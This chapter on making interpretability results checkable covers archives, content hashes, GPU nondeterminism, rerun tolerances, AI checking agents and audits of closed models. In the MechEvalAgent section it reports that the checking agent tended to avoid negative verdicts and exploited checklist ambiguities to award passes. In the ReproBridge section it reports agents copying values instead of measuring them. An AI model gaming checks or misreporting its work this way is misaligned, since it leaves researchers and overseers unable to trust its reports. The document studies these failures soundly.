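Machine-learning researchers used to look up code and benchmark results on Papers with Code, a free site that linked papers to their repositories and kept thousands of leaderboards. The site, which Meta had owned since 2019, closed in July 2025 with little warning, and its address now forwards to a Hugging Face page of trending papers. Copies of its data survive because it had offered regular downloads. But links to individual leaderboards no longer lead to them, and a rescued copy of a leaderboard is hard to check unless somebody recorded its digest while the site was running. A paper by Lan and colleagues, published a year after the closure, still lists Papers with Code among the existing archives.

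The site did much of what a registry should do, but it depended on one company's willingness to pay for it. General research archives have better long-term plans, though their websites are less engaging.

Zenodo, run by the physics laboratory CERN, accepts almost any kind of research file. It gives each version its own DOI, plus another that always leads to the latest version. After a short grace period for fixing mistakes, an author can change a file only by creating a new version. If Zenodo removes a record, its DOI still leads to a page showing that the record existed.

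The Open Science Framework (OSF) hosts projects, whose files their owners can change, and registrations, which are frozen, dated copies. A paper that cites a plan should therefore link to the registration. Withdrawing a registration leaves a public notice in its place.

Software Heritage collects public source code, including most of GitHub. It computes its identifiers from the content, so anyone who has a file can compute its identifier without querying the archive. For a single file, the command `git hash-object results.json` prints the 40 digits that follow `swh:1:cnt:`. The scheme uses the same SHA-1 computation as Git and is equally vulnerable to deliberate collisions.

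| Place | Can an entry change silently? | Digests |
|---|---|---|
| Neuronpedia | Unclear; the home page gives no rule | None on the home page |
| Hugging Face Hub | Yes with a `main` link, no with a commit link | SHA-256 for large files, SHA-1 for small ones |
| MIB leaderboards | Yes, if the team's link has no commit | The submission steps ask for none |
| ARBOR boards | GitHub marks edits, but whole discussions can disappear | None |
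| Zenodo | Not after the grace period | MD5 |
| OSF registration | No | MD5 and SHA-256 |
| Software Heritage | No | The identifier contains one |

Because Zenodo relies on MD5, the SHA-256 digests in the researcher's manifest are still necessary.

A permanent identifier specifies which files a paper refers to but does not guarantee that readers can open them. *Making AI-Assisted Claims Independently Challengeable* (2026) gives Zenodo DOIs for an evidence package, a program that verifies it and a set of files for reviewers, but warns that the DOIs "do not represent present public access".

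Preprint servers are a poor substitute for an archive. *We Fixed the Scorer First* (2026) was submitted to arXiv as a PDF in September 2026, and arXiv refused the accompanying plans and scripts because that route accepts only a single PDF file. The paper therefore comes with SHA-256 and MD5 digests for 41 files that readers have to request. Until the files are released, readers have nothing to check against the digests. A Zenodo deposit would have let readers download and check every file that could be made public.

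Removing names for anonymous review changes a file's hash. *ContextEcho* (2026), a benchmark for how models' behaviour drifts in long coding sessions, publishes SHA-256 digests of its 15 preregistration documents. In the reviewers' copies, a placeholder replaces the author line, so the six documents with an author line fail the check and the other nine pass. Keeping names in a separate file would have avoided this. The researcher's `manifest.json` has the same problem if the address of her code repository contains her user name. She can move the address to the archive's description, since the commit already identifies the code.

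The EvalEval coalition, a group of AI evaluation researchers, has published a shared JSON format for evaluation results. It records details such as the model tested, the settings used and who reported the score. This makes benchmark results from different sources easier to compare, but it is only a format, so the files still have to be archived somewhere. It also wasn't designed for interventions inside a model, so using it for patching scores would require adding fields for the hook point and the corruption method.

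### Attempts to register claims together with hashes

As of October 2026, no public registry that accepts interpretability claims with content hashes is widely used. Several projects have built parts of one.

AutoMechInterp has the most suitable format. Its guide to submitting a claim bundle recommends sharing the whole bundle along with the review report, the digest or version of the test rules, and a record of the software environment.

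AutoMechInterp also has a "no-silent-drift" policy for changes to its thresholds. This matters in a registry because a claim accepted under last year's rules might fail this year's. Its documentation describes how to submit a bundle but includes no public list of accepted or rejected claims where a reader could look up head 9.9.

Two smaller tools record hashes. Assay keeps an append-only public ledger of SHA-256 fingerprints for bundles of evidence about AI systems. The files stay with their author, so a reader can compare a bundle with the ledger only if the author shares it. *results cli* links each claim in a manuscript to a run, the run to its output files and each file to its SHA-256 digest. It hashes the inputs before the run starts. When a file drops out of a project, the author can record the reason and name its replacement, and a public registry should handle corrections the same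 way. However, its ledger is part of the author's own project, and nobody else can search it.

Other projects focus on the claims. *Public Registries*, which is not specific to interpretability, offers separate JSON files for claims, evidence, counterexamples and follow-up actions. The accompanying *Registry Notes* include a `downgrade_trigger` field, where the author states what would narrow, weaken or retract the claim. For head 9.9, she could enter "another head scores higher on 500 new pairs". Mechanistic Validity's *Verdict Tier 5* applies a similar idea to published interpretability findings. A claim in the highest tier moves down if someone refutes one of its quantitative predictions or finds a component it did not explain.

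The largest experiment with public records of individual claims covered machine learning in general. In Hugging Face's *ICML 2026 Agent Repro* (2026), a challenge that ran from 15 July to 2 August, participants used coding agents to reproduce ICML papers and published a logbook for each attempt. According to a summary of Abid's *What We Learned by Reproducing 2,200 papers from ICML*, they produced 6,816 logbooks on 2,226 papers. The organisers welcomed negative results and offered $500 in computing credits for the best one.

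Hugging Face's *Reproducing ICML 2026* challenge requires a page for each major claim and a bundle with the code, outputs and logs, but it does not require digests. The logging software automatically records each output file's path, size and type, so a changed file of the same size would look the same in the log. The bundle goes into a bucket, a type of Hub storage that keeps no version history. The organisers froze the verdicts when the challenge ended, but the logbooks belong to the participants, who can presumably still edit the pages behind those verdicts.

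The challenge also showed why a registry must be able to hold conflicting entries. In a Hugging Face discussion, one participant counted 405 claims that had been verified in some logbooks and falsified in others, although the same language model had judged every attempt. A single status per claim would have hidden these disagreements, which are the cases where a reader most needs the original files.

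Software package registries are further along. Go, a programming language from Google, has a public transparency log with the expected checksum of every package version, so nobody can quietly replace a published version. *Cryptographic Registry Provenance* (McCann, 2026), a single-author paper from a software company, proposes that the registry sign every package it accepts, as well as the publisher. None of the eight package systems it compares requires both signatures and has the user's software enforce them. An interpretability registry could add its own signature with little effort. Researchers would then have proof that the registry had accepted exactly these files, and a reader who found a copy elsewhere could tell where it came from.

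### A proposed platform for continuous review

Lan and colleagues propose a site where the community would keep reviewing interpretability research after publication. It would hold experiment repositories with hypotheses, evidence and links to code and papers. Researchers could upload results too small for a paper, including negative results, repeated experiments and abandoned work, and others could build on them. Separate pages would collect debate about a particular claim or a proposed guideline for good experiments.

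In one of their examples, a researcher retested the indirect-object circuit with a method called causal scrubbing and recovered only a fraction of the original logit difference. This is an important qualification to a well-known paper, but it appeared in a comment under a blog post, where few readers of the paper will find it.

Users would build a dependency graph that traces a claim to its sources. The claim "Head 9.9 matters most" might depend on the patching scores, which depend on the choice to swap names and on the 500 sentence pairs. Each link could point to a specific plot or passage instead of a whole paper. A critic could keep asking what a statement depends on until both sides accept the remaining assumptions. If someone later refuted one of these assumptions, the software would lower its estimate of the claim's validity and alert people who follow the claim. Lan and colleagues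 regard such estimates as suggestions for human readers. People who disagree about what a claim depends on could keep separate versions of its graph.

Lan and colleagues answer five possible objections to standards. The first is that an explanation is good enough if it works in practice, for instance if it lets engineers steer a model. They reply that somebody still has to define and measure good steering. The second is that standards would stifle new methods, so they propose keeping the rules minimal and dropping any that nobody can justify. The third is that some qualities are too hard to define. They would not impose a universal threshold for steering, but they would ask for tests that represent real use and mark a claim as uncertain if those are missing. The fourth is that it is too early for standards, and they answer that the growing volume of research will be harder to organise later.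 The fifth is that techniques change quickly, but they expect activation patching, steering and circuit discovery to last.

These answers support the guidelines more strongly than they support the platform. The platform's main risk is that nobody will use it, and Lan and colleagues acknowledge that it has no users yet. They hope to attract reviewers with public portfolios and credit for partial contributions. To reduce clutter, the platform could remove claims that users vote down, but a lasting registry should keep rejected claims visible, along with the reasons for their rejection. The graphs would also have to end in fixed versions of files, preferably with digests, or the evidence could change while the argument based on it stayed the same.

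### Where the files of the running example go

The researcher doesn't have to wait for such a platform. The six listed files of her release add up to about 1.65 megabytes, which any of the archives will accept, and she can divide the material like this:

| Material | Place | Identifier |
|---|---|---|
| Plan for the 500 new sentence pairs | OSF registration | The registration's DOI |
| Complete release folder with manifest, signature and timestamp | Zenodo | The DOI of this version |
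| History of the code | GitHub, with a copy in Software Heritage | `swh:1:rev:<40 hex digits>` |
| Extra copy of the prompts and scores for easy loading | Hugging Face Hub | The commit |
| Weights of GPT-2 small | Already on the Hub | The revision and SHA-256 digest in the manifest |

The 40 digits in the third row are the Git commit hash that her manifest already lists. She should ask Software Heritage to archive the repository now instead of waiting for its next automatic visit. Neuronpedia isn't relevant here because she didn't use an SAE. MIB would become relevant if she developed her patching procedure into a general method for finding circuits.

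Zenodo lets an author reserve a DOI before she publishes a record, so she can include it in the paper. If she also wants it in a README file, she must add that file to the folder before she hashes anything. After publishing, she downloads the record into an empty folder and checks every digest, in case something went wrong during the upload.

Her paper should cite the DOI of the exact version, since the DOI for all versions will lead to different files after a correction. She should print the manifest's digest beside it:

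```
Data and code: Zenodo, version 1, doi:10.5281/zenodo.<number>
SHA-256 of manifest.json: <64 hex digits>
Score of head 9.9: results.json, key "9.9"
```

If she later finds a mistake in `prompts.json`, she uploads a second version with a new manifest and explains the change in both records' descriptions. Readers who follow the DOI in the paper still get the files that produced 0.30, along with a notice that a newer version exists.

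## Rerunning the analysis: when hashes should match and when they cannot

A stranger who follows the DOI in the researcher's paper gets a folder of files. To check it, he can recompute the digests, recompute the scores from the stored measurements, or run the model again. Each check takes more work than the one before and can find errors the earlier ones miss.

| Depth | What he needs | Rough time for the running example | Agreement to expect |
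|---|---|---|---|
| Digests | The files, and the manifest's digest from the paper | Seconds | Every byte |
| Scores from `raw.csv` | Python and a short script | Seconds, once he has written the script | All 144 published scores |
| New run of the model | GPT-2 small, preferably a graphics card (GPU) | Minutes on a GPU, perhaps an hour on a laptop | Scores within a tolerance, rarely the same bytes |

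### Checking the files and the arithmetic

The checker starts with `manifest.json`, because the other digests are only as good as the file that lists them. The command `shasum -a 256 manifest.json` must print the value in the paper. This script then checks the rest of the folder:

```
import hashlib, json, pathlib

root = pathlib.Path("release")
text = (root / "manifest.json").read_text(encoding="utf-8")
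listed = {f["path"]: f for f in json.loads(text)["files"]}
extra = {"manifest.json", "manifest.sha256",
         "<signature file>", "token.tsr"}

for path, entry in listed.items():
    data = (root / path).read_bytes()
    same = (len(data) == entry["bytes"] and
            hashlib.sha256(data).hexdigest() == entry["sha256"])
    print("ok  " if same else "FAIL", path)

for file in root.rglob("*"):
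    name = file.relative_to(root).as_posix()
    if file.is_file() and name not in listed and name not in extra:
        print("not listed:", name)
```

A more careful version would also refuse paths that lead out of the folder. Hashes must match exactly at this level. If `prompts.json` fails, the checker should download it again. If it fails a second time, the checker should write to the researcher before continuing, since the cause could be a stray line ending or a different set of sentences. A file can also change between the check and the run, which Fisa lists as one of the limits of his software for local models. Making the folder read-only before the check removes most of that risk.

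Next, the checker recomputes each head's score by averaging its logit differences in `raw.csv` over the 500 sentence pairs, applying the formula in the manifest and rounding to two decimals. He should write his own script, because the researcher's would repeat any mistake it contains. His 144 scores should equal hers, and if he saves them in the same canonical form, his file should have the same digest as `results.json`. If his program adds the 500 numbers in a different order, the results may differ around the sixteenth digit, but this changes a rounded score only when the unrounded value lies almost exactly on a rounding boundary.

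Recomputing a summary takes little compute and catches errors. In the study by Bai and colleagues, a human expert noticed that an AI-written project had reported a value of +0.13 for one neuron as if it covered the whole task, when it came from the translation part alone.

Someone who made up all 73,000 rows of `raw.csv` would pass both checks, so only a new run can test whether the model produces these numbers. The checker can run the model on a random sample of sentence pairs, rather than all of them, and compare the results with `raw.csv` row by row. Comparing only averages is weaker, because errors in opposite directions can cancel. If 10% of the pairs have false values, a sample of 20 pairs misses all of them about 12% of the time (0.9^20 ≈ 0.12), and a sample of 50 does so about 0.5% of the time.

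### Why a new run rarely gives the same bytes

Computers round after every addition, so the order of the additions affects the result. In Python, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. The two results differ by about one part in five quadrillion, and their digests have nothing in common:

```
import hashlib

for total in [(0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3, 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3)]:
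    print(total, hashlib.sha256(str(total).encode()).hexdigest())
```

Longer sums can give more different results when the order of addition changes. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025) includes a test with eight numbers whose exact sum is zero. Adding them in 10,000 random orders produced 102 different totals, all within 10^-16 of zero.

A language model consists largely of such sums. In GPT-2 small, an entry in a matrix product is often the sum of 768 products. GPU programs called kernels split a long sum into parts, add up each part separately and combine the results. The split depends on the size of the job, the type of GPU and the software version.

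Thinking Machines Lab points out that a language model's ordinary forward pass, from input to prediction, does not need the kernels that many people blame for the differences. In those kernels, the GPU's processing units race, and their results are added in the order they finish. The lab multiplied the same two matrices 1,000 times on one GPU and got exactly the same bits each time. A checker with the same GPU, software and settings therefore has a good chance of matching the researcher's `raw.csv` exactly. The chance is lower if the method also needs a backward pass, which calculates gradients, because some common kernels for that pass do have races.

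The lab traced most of the variation in model services to batch size, the number of inputs that the GPU processes together. A kernel may split its sums one way for a small batch and another way for a large one, so the result for one prompt depends on how many other prompts were in the batch. On a shared server, this number changes with the traffic. The lab sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times to a Qwen model with 235 billion parameters, with random sampling switched off, and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens (words or pieces of words). After that, 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City".

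The researcher should add her batch size to the manifest, because a colleague who runs 20 sentences at a time instead of 50 may get different last digits even on an identical machine.

The size of the differences depends on the number format. The 32-bit format FP32 keeps 23 bits of each number's fraction, while the 16-bit formats keep fewer, 10 in FP16 and 7 in BF16. Near 20, neighbouring BF16 numbers are 0.125 apart, so the difference between two logits of that size can be 3.5 or 3.625 but not 3.6. Neighbouring FP32 numbers there are about 0.000002 apart. In *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) ran four models on 12 set-ups, combining two types of GPU, two or four GPUs, and three batch sizes. One reasoning model's accuracy on a set of competition maths problems had a standard deviation across the set-ups of 9.15 percentage points in BF16, 5.74 in FP16 and zero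 in FP32. The length of its answers had a standard deviation of about 9,000 tokens in BF16.

Small rounding errors can have such large effects because a model generates text one token at a time, and each token influences the ones after it. In one of Yuan and colleagues' examples, a model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91% in one run. In another, "have" led by 46.65% to 46.64%, and the two answers diverged from that word on. The running example is safer because each run is a single pass over a fixed sentence. A researcher who studies a model's internal values while it reasons should save the generated text as a file and run the analysis on that file. Otherwise a checker may measure the model on a different text.

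FP32 makes the differences small but doesn't remove them. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (Cooper, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) compared NVIDIA's A100, L40S and H100 GPUs. In BF16, between 31% and 100% of the problems in a benchmark got a different answer text on at least one pair of GPUs. With weights kept in BF16 but calculations done in FP32, at most 0.51% did. Even then, the gap between the two highest logits was identical to the last bit at only 4.0% of positions for the A100 and L40S, and at 2.3% in comparisons with the H100. A check that hashes the answers would therefore nearly always pass, but one that hashes the logits, which patching scores are calculated from, would nearly always fail.

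Software can also choose its kernels by timing several candidates on the local machine and keeping the fastest. When Cooper and colleagues ran the same search on all three GPUs, it picked the same settings for only three of nine matrix shapes. Repeating the search on a single GPU changed the choice for one of the nine. Updating a library can also change which kernel runs, because the new version may include different kernels.

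Some unexplained differences come from the inputs rather than the hardware. The prompt template for Llama 3.2, one of the models Cooper and colleagues used, inserts the current date, so experiments that ran past midnight gave the model different inputs. This alone created apparent differences between GPUs on up to 37.6% of prompts. Using the same date in every run removed them. A checker who gets different numbers should compare the token lists the model received before blaming rounding. Those lists contain only whole numbers and must match exactly.

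### How far special kernels help

Kernels that always add in the same order can remove the variation. Thinking Machines Lab wrote a set whose results do not depend on batch size, and with these all 1,000 answers about Feynman were identical. The kernels were slower, though. A test with 1,000 requests to a smaller model took 42 seconds instead of 26, and it had taken 55 before the lab improved one of the kernels. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes a deterministic mode for SGLang, a program for running language models, that builds on this work. Gond, Kamath and colleagues argue in *LLM-42* that such kernels slow down every request, even those that don't need exact repetition. Their system generates text quickly, checks it against a slower deterministic run and goes back if the two differ.

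All of this makes results repeatable on one type of GPU. Cooper and colleagues also made the order of additions depend only on the shape of the matrices, not on the GPU. They tested seven matrix multiplications on the three GPUs, and the digests matched across all three for every one. With the standard kernels, none of the seven gave the same bits on all three. Other parts of the model, such as attention, still used standard kernels, so the gap between the top two logits was bit-identical at only 9.6% of positions in comparisons with the H100, against 98.4% between the other two GPUs.

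A new run can produce a matching digest, but currently only with the same hardware and settings or with specially written software. A match would be strong evidence that nothing differed between the runs. A mismatch usually has a harmless cause, so it is weak evidence of a problem.

### Setting a tolerance in advance

Checkers should require exact matches for copied material, including prompts, code, weights and stored outputs, but allow a tolerance for recomputed numbers. The researcher has to state that tolerance before anyone reruns her work. Otherwise she could call any deviation small enough, and a hostile checker could call any deviation too large.

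A good tolerance comes from repeated runs. Wang, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *ReproBridge*, a study of how AI agents reproduce machine-learning papers, had five people carry out each experiment independently on separate servers. From the mean $\bar{x}$ and standard deviation $s$ of the five results they calculated the range

$$\bar{x} \pm \max\left(3.04\,s,\; 0.01\,|\bar{x}|\right)$$

and counted a later result as a match if it fell inside. The factor 3.04 allows for both the noise in a new run and the uncertainty of an average based on only five. If the results follow a normal distribution, a faithful new run lands within 3.04 *s* of the mean 95% of the time. The second term sets a minimum of 1%, so that five nearly identical results don't produce an absurdly narrow range.

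This rule suits a single headline number better than a table of 144 scores. For heads with scores near zero, 1% of the score is almost nothing, which leaves the 95% range as the only usable tolerance. If this were true of all heads, about seven would fail in an honest rerun. The researcher is better off with one absolute tolerance for the whole table.

Suppose she runs her experiment five times: twice on her own GPU with different batch sizes, once on each of two rented GPUs of other types, and once on a laptop without a GPU. No unrounded score differs by more than 0.00003 between any two runs, so she writes a tolerance of 0.0005 into the manifest. To test whether the tolerance would catch mistakes, she deliberately makes three, separately: shifting the layer number by one, dividing before averaging, and switching to BF16. If one of these leaves every score within 0.0005 of the original,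 the tolerance cannot detect that mistake, and she should say so in the manifest.

The checker compares his scores with the unrounded ones he calculated from `raw.csv`, because rounding in `results.json can` move a score by up to 0.005, ten times the tolerance. He gets 0.30021 for head 9.9, compared with 0.30019 from her data, and none of the other 143 heads differs by more than 0.00004. The rerun passes, although no digest of its output matches hers.

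Now suppose that she had used BF16, that her five runs had differed by up to 0.003, and that the top two heads had been close:

| Head | Her score | The checker's score | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9 | 0.302 | 0.299 | −0.003 |
| 9.6 | 0.298 | 0.301 | +0.003 |

With a tolerance of 0.005, both scores pass, but the heads have swapped places, so her claim that "Head 9.9 matters most" has not reproduced. If each score may move by τ, the order of two heads is guaranteed to hold only when the gap between them is more than 2τ. Here the gap is 0.004 and 2τ is 0.010, so she should have written that heads 9.9 and 9.6 share first place. In the original example, the gap is 0.06 and 2τ is 0.001, so the order would hold.

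Higher precision makes such swaps rarer but cannot eliminate them. Cooper and colleagues measured how often a model's two best next tokens were nearly tied, and found that the share of ties close enough to flip shrank roughly in proportion to the rounding error.

Tests of whether a company is running the model it advertises work on the same principle. In *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025), a checker feeds a generated text into a trusted copy of the model with the same random seed and sees which token the copy would have chosen at each position. In honest runs, over 98% of tokens match. Where they differ, a score records how strongly the copy preferred its own choice. The checker averages these scores over many tokens and compares the average with a threshold from honest runs on all the hardware the checker accepts. About 300 tokens were enough to detect 4-bit compression of the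 weights almost perfectly. With compressed fingerprints of the model's internal values, two tokens were enough.

Accepting more kinds of hardware makes a check less sensitive. When Karvonen and colleagues pooled honest runs from A100 and H200 GPUs for one of the models, the wider spread made it harder to notice a small change in the sampling temperature, which controls how random the output is. The researcher would have the same problem if she set one tolerance for both FP32 and BF16 runs. A threshold also has to suit the model. *TOPLOC* (2025), an earlier fingerprinting method, reports 100% accuracy at detecting a changed model, prompt or precision, but Karvonen and colleagues argue that its single threshold for all models fails on subtler changes such as compressed weights.

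A tolerance for rounding does not cover other sources of variation. Switching to new sentences will change the patching scores much more than switching to a new GPU, and retraining a sparse autoencoder from another seed can change the features it learns. The checker should therefore report what he repeated and what he changed. AutoMechInterp also recommends publishing the number of reruns, whether they agreed, and any parts known to vary between runs.

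### An AI system that reruns interpretability research

MechEvalAgent, the checking agent that Bai and colleagues built, is the most detailed test so far of reruns in interpretability. They gave it 30 pieces of research in three groups of ten:

- AI-written replications of published findings, such as the indirect-object circuit in GPT-2 small;
- AI-written studies of open questions, such as how a model represents sarcasm;
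- human-written code repositories that accompany published papers.

The system is based on Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, and works through checklists of yes-or-no items on coherence, reproducibility and generalizability. For coherence, it checks, among other things, whether the conclusions match the results and whether the code follows the plan. For reproducibility, it checks that the code runs without errors and calculates what it should, and that a fresh run gives results within 5% of the original. For generalizability, it tests the finding on a new model and on new data. The agent that repeats the experiment has no access to the original report, so it cannot copy the expected numbers. A second agent then compares the new results with the original report. Bai and colleagues ran every evaluation three times and counted an item as passed only if it passed all three.

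Eighty percent of the projects failed at least one item on coherence. The failure rate of over 90% on reproducibility overstates the problem, because a single failed item is enough and the list includes items on tidiness, such as whether a block of code repeats an earlier one. A project can therefore fail even if all its numbers are right. Among the more serious failures, one human-written repository had no code for two of the experiments in its paper, and another contained a notebook file that would not open. None of the 20 AI-written projects passed the item on error bars or statistical tests, compared with six of the ten human-written ones. Without a measure of uncertainty, a checker has little basis for judging whether a deviation matters.

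Human experts worked through the same checklists and found 87 problems. MechEvalAgent found 67 of these and reported 51 more. Its verdicts agreed with the experts' on over 80% of items. When the system could read only the report, or could read the code but not run it, agreement fell to about 45% on average, below the 50% expected from tossing a coin for each item. The restricted versions marked too many items as failed, presumably because they could not confirm work that was in fact fine. This result is discouraging for journals that ask reviewers to judge a paper without running its code.

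When MechEvalAgent scored all the examples instead of the first 20, the correlation rose from 0.66 to 0.72. This increase of about 9% exceeded the 5% tolerance, but a 10% tolerance would have allowed it. A rule that only penalises worse results would also have allowed it, because the rerun made the circuit look better. The discrepancy appeared in all three evaluations, but the human expert who checked this project found nothing wrong.

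The comparison with humans has limits. Only three human experts took part, all of whom co-wrote the study, and each project had just one. The same experts rated the quality of the system's evaluations at more than 4.7 out of 5. Some of the 51 additional problems may be disagreements about the checklist rather than oversights. On the item about repeated code, for example, the system and the experts agreed only 30–40% of the time. Bai and colleagues also noticed that the agent tended to avoid negative verdicts and used ambiguities in the checklist to award a pass.

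MechEvalAgent saves time. The experts averaged one hour for a replication, 2.3 hours for a study of an open question and 3.35 hours for a human-written repository. The system took less than half an hour for most AI-written projects and about an hour for human-written ones.

### Keeping the repairs

Checkers spend much of their time getting old code to run. They install compatible libraries, find the right settings and fix bugs, and the next checker usually has to repeat the work. Wang, Meng and colleagues tested what happens if somebody saves this work. Their system, ReproBridge, uses AI agents to turn a paper and its code into a package with repaired code, installation instructions, a script that starts each experiment, and a guide that explains every change.

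The test covered 36 papers from ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference, with 1,029 published numbers as targets. Four AI models tried to reproduce the numbers, once from the original code and once from the package. Each attempt started in a new session without access to the earlier work.

| Model | Success with the original code | Success with the package | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
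| Claude Opus 5 | 89.2% | 94.7% | 5.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 76.5% | 93.3% | 16.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 72.3% | 91.6% | 19.3 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 67.6% | 90.8% | 23.2 |

The weakest model gained most, which suggests that much of the skill in reproducing a paper lies in guessing what it leaves out. One paper's released code gave all 10,000 validation images the same label. Gemini got a loss (a measure of error) of 8.898 from the original code and 2.288 from the package, close to the published 2.303. Another paper didn't explain how to combine several distances. One model added them and got 60, while the guide specified the average, which gave the correct 15.

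These success rates apply only to numbers that people had already reproduced. The study began with 1,463 numbers, of which 12.5% came out differently in the human reruns and 17.1% could not be tested because of missing files, broken code or limited resources. In the first round of tests, the packages turned 813 failures into successes but also turned 136 successes into failures, in some cases because they preserved a wrong choice. Nobody has yet tested whether the packages help human researchers as much as they help AI agents.

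A number within tolerance doesn't prove that the right computation ran. Wang, Meng and colleagues had a separate AI system inspect the code and logs behind every match. In the first round, it rejected 173 of Gemini's 869 matches from the original code, for faults such as copying a value instead of measuring it. With the packages, it rejected only 6 of 938. In a sample that two people reviewed by hand, the AI system missed 8 of 39 invalid results and wrongly rejected 4 of 779 valid ones.

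Building the packages cost about $140 per paper in AI model fees. They make later attempts cheaper, and the savings would cover those fees after 8 to 13 rounds of reuse with the three Claude models, or about 76 with Gemini, which is much cheaper to begin with. Few papers attract that many checkers, so the better reason to build the packages is that more reruns succeed with them.

In the running example, a checker may find that `patch.py` no longer works with the current version of a library. If he repairs the script, its digest will no longer match the manifest, as intended. He can publish the repaired script as a new release with its own manifest, the digest of the original and a note on each change. The next checker can then run the repaired script and compare it with the original line by line to see whether the repair could have affected the score of head 9.9.

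## Checking results on models that are not public

Suppose the researcher joins an AI company and repeats her experiment on its newest model, whose weights the company keeps secret. She publishes the same kind of folder as before. A stranger can still check every digest and recompute the scores from `raw.csv`, but he can't run the model, so he can't tell real measurements from invented ones.

Paying for access to the model doesn't help, because the company's service returns text and patching needs the model's internal values. Even methods that check only the text, such as DiFR, require the weights, the full prompt and the random seed. Song (2026) points out in *FlashProve-Next* that a customer of a closed model never has all three.

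When a model is not public, the manifest can still include `weights_sha256`, but outside readers have no file to compare it with. The digest could come from a file of random numbers. Even if it is genuine, readers have only the researcher's word that the rows of `raw.csv` came from that model. Publishing the digest early is still useful because someone who later gets access to the weights, such as an auditor or a court, perhaps years later, can check whether the company has changed them since. The digest usually needs no salt because nobody can guess billions of weights. The exception is when a company secretly uses an unmodified public model, since anyone could identify it by hashing public models and comparing the digests.

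### Testing the method on an open model

The easiest substitute is to try the same method on a model that anyone can download. In 2024 Anthropic reported using sparse autoencoders (SAEs) to extract millions of features from its closed model Claude 3 Sonnet, and steering the model by strengthening or weakening those features. Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026), in *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, repeated the main steps on Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, using a public set of SAEs with about 32,000 features for each of the model's 32 layers.

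The basic effects held. One feature in layer 18 responded to coffee in English, German and Japanese, and it responded more strongly the closer a sentence came to the subject. Strengthening the feature made the model complete "My favorite drink is" with coffee instead of a margarita. Weakening it removed coffee from a sentence about Swedish breakfasts.

Other features behaved less well. One in layer 29, labelled "references to coffee", responded to the letters "coff" and so also to coffins. When Ronge and colleagues suppressed it in a sentence about a funeral, the model wrote "casket". Slightly strengthening a tennis feature changed the model's stated favourite sport from baseball to soccer, and strengthening it further changed the answer to tennis. A feature labelled as being about climate change was active on over 96% of all tokens. Steering worked best in the middle layers, while in early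 layers it tended to produce chaotic output and in late ones it had little effect. Ronge and colleagues picked their examples by hand and don't claim they are representative, so we can't tell from these failures how common such features are.

The Llama replication does not test Anthropic's own measurements. The largest SAE in the original study had about 34 million features, roughly a thousand times as many as each Llama SAE, and a language model wrote the labels in both studies. The replication openly relies on universality, the assumption that similar features arise in different models. Claude's features could be clean even if Llama's are messy, and clean features in Llama would not rule out a mistake in Anthropic's numbers.

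A replication on an open model is more informative when the right answer is already known. In 2025, the interpretability company Goodfire ran such a replication of circuit tracing, a method Anthropic had introduced earlier that year. The method involves training a cross-layer transcoder, a network that approximates part of the model's computation with sparse features, and then tracing how those features lead to an answer. *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* applied it to GPT-2 small with prompts such as "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17", where a sensible continuation is a number above 11. Earlier work by Hanna, Liu and Variengien had found neurons that promote later years and suppress earlier ones.

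The transcoder did find features that favour large numbers, but the results were less clear. One of the most influential features promoted years above 60 almost regardless of the starting year, so it could support 62 as the end of a war that began in 90. Another had an effect only when the starting year was 11. For many features, the texts that activated them most suggested a different role from their measured effect on the answer. Goodfire had selected the features with a single prompt and suspects that using more prompts would remove some of the irrelevant ones. Testing a method on a case where the answer is already known can reveal faults in the method, but not whether somebody misread its results on another occasion.

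The researcher can do the same with almost no extra work by also running her `patch.py` on GPT-2 small and publishing both sets of results. Anyone who reruns the GPT-2 experiment may find a bug that also affects the results on the non-public model.

### Letting a third party see the weights

The company can also let one outside auditor hash the weights on its premises, compare the digest with the manifest, run `patch.py` and sign a report. Fifty runs may be enough, but the auditor should choose them from the rows on which the claim depends, and only after the company has published the digest of `raw.csv`. If the new model has as many heads as GPT-2 small, there are 73,000 runs in all. Someone could fake the claim about the top head by altering only that head's 500 rows, and 50 runs picked at random from all 73,000 would miss every altered row about 71% of the time.

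Everyone else then has to trust the auditor, whom the company may be paying. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, observe that current audits rely on contracts and manual processes, and restricted access to models makes the audits hard to verify. The auditor also needs evidence that the file on the company's server is the model its customers use.

Escrow postpones the check until an agreed date or event. The company deposits the weights with a custodian, who confirms the digest on arrival and keeps the file until then. Once the custodian releases it, anyone can rerun the experiment. The deposit has to include the tokenizer, code and software environment, because the weights alone may be unusable after ten years. To lower the risk of theft, the company can encrypt the deposit and divide the key among several custodians, so that none can open it alone. Someone must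 then check the contents before encryption, because otherwise the company could deposit unusable files without anyone noticing until the release. A researcher in 2026 also has little reason to worry about a check that won't be possible until 2040.

### Running the analysis in attested hardware

A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a shielded part of a computer whose memory the hardware encrypts, so that the machine's owner can't read or alter what runs inside. When the TEE starts, the hardware computes hashes, called measurements, of the software it loads. The chip signs the measurements, along with any data the program adds, using a key that is meant never to leave the chip. To check this signed statement, called an attestation, a reader verifies the signature with the manufacturer's public key and compares the measurements with those of a program whose source code is public.

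Schnabl and colleagues designed a protocol for safety tests around this. Applied to the patching experiment, it would go like this:

1. The TEE starts from a public software image, creates a pair of keys, and attests to the image and the public key.
2. The company checks the attestation and sends the weights, encrypted so that only this TEE can read them. An auditor sends `patch.py` and `prompts.json` in the same way.
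3. The TEE hashes all three and runs the code in a sandbox, which keeps it from tampering with the record.
4. The TEE signs a statement that ties the digests of the model, the code and the prompts to the scores, and publishes it in a transparency log.

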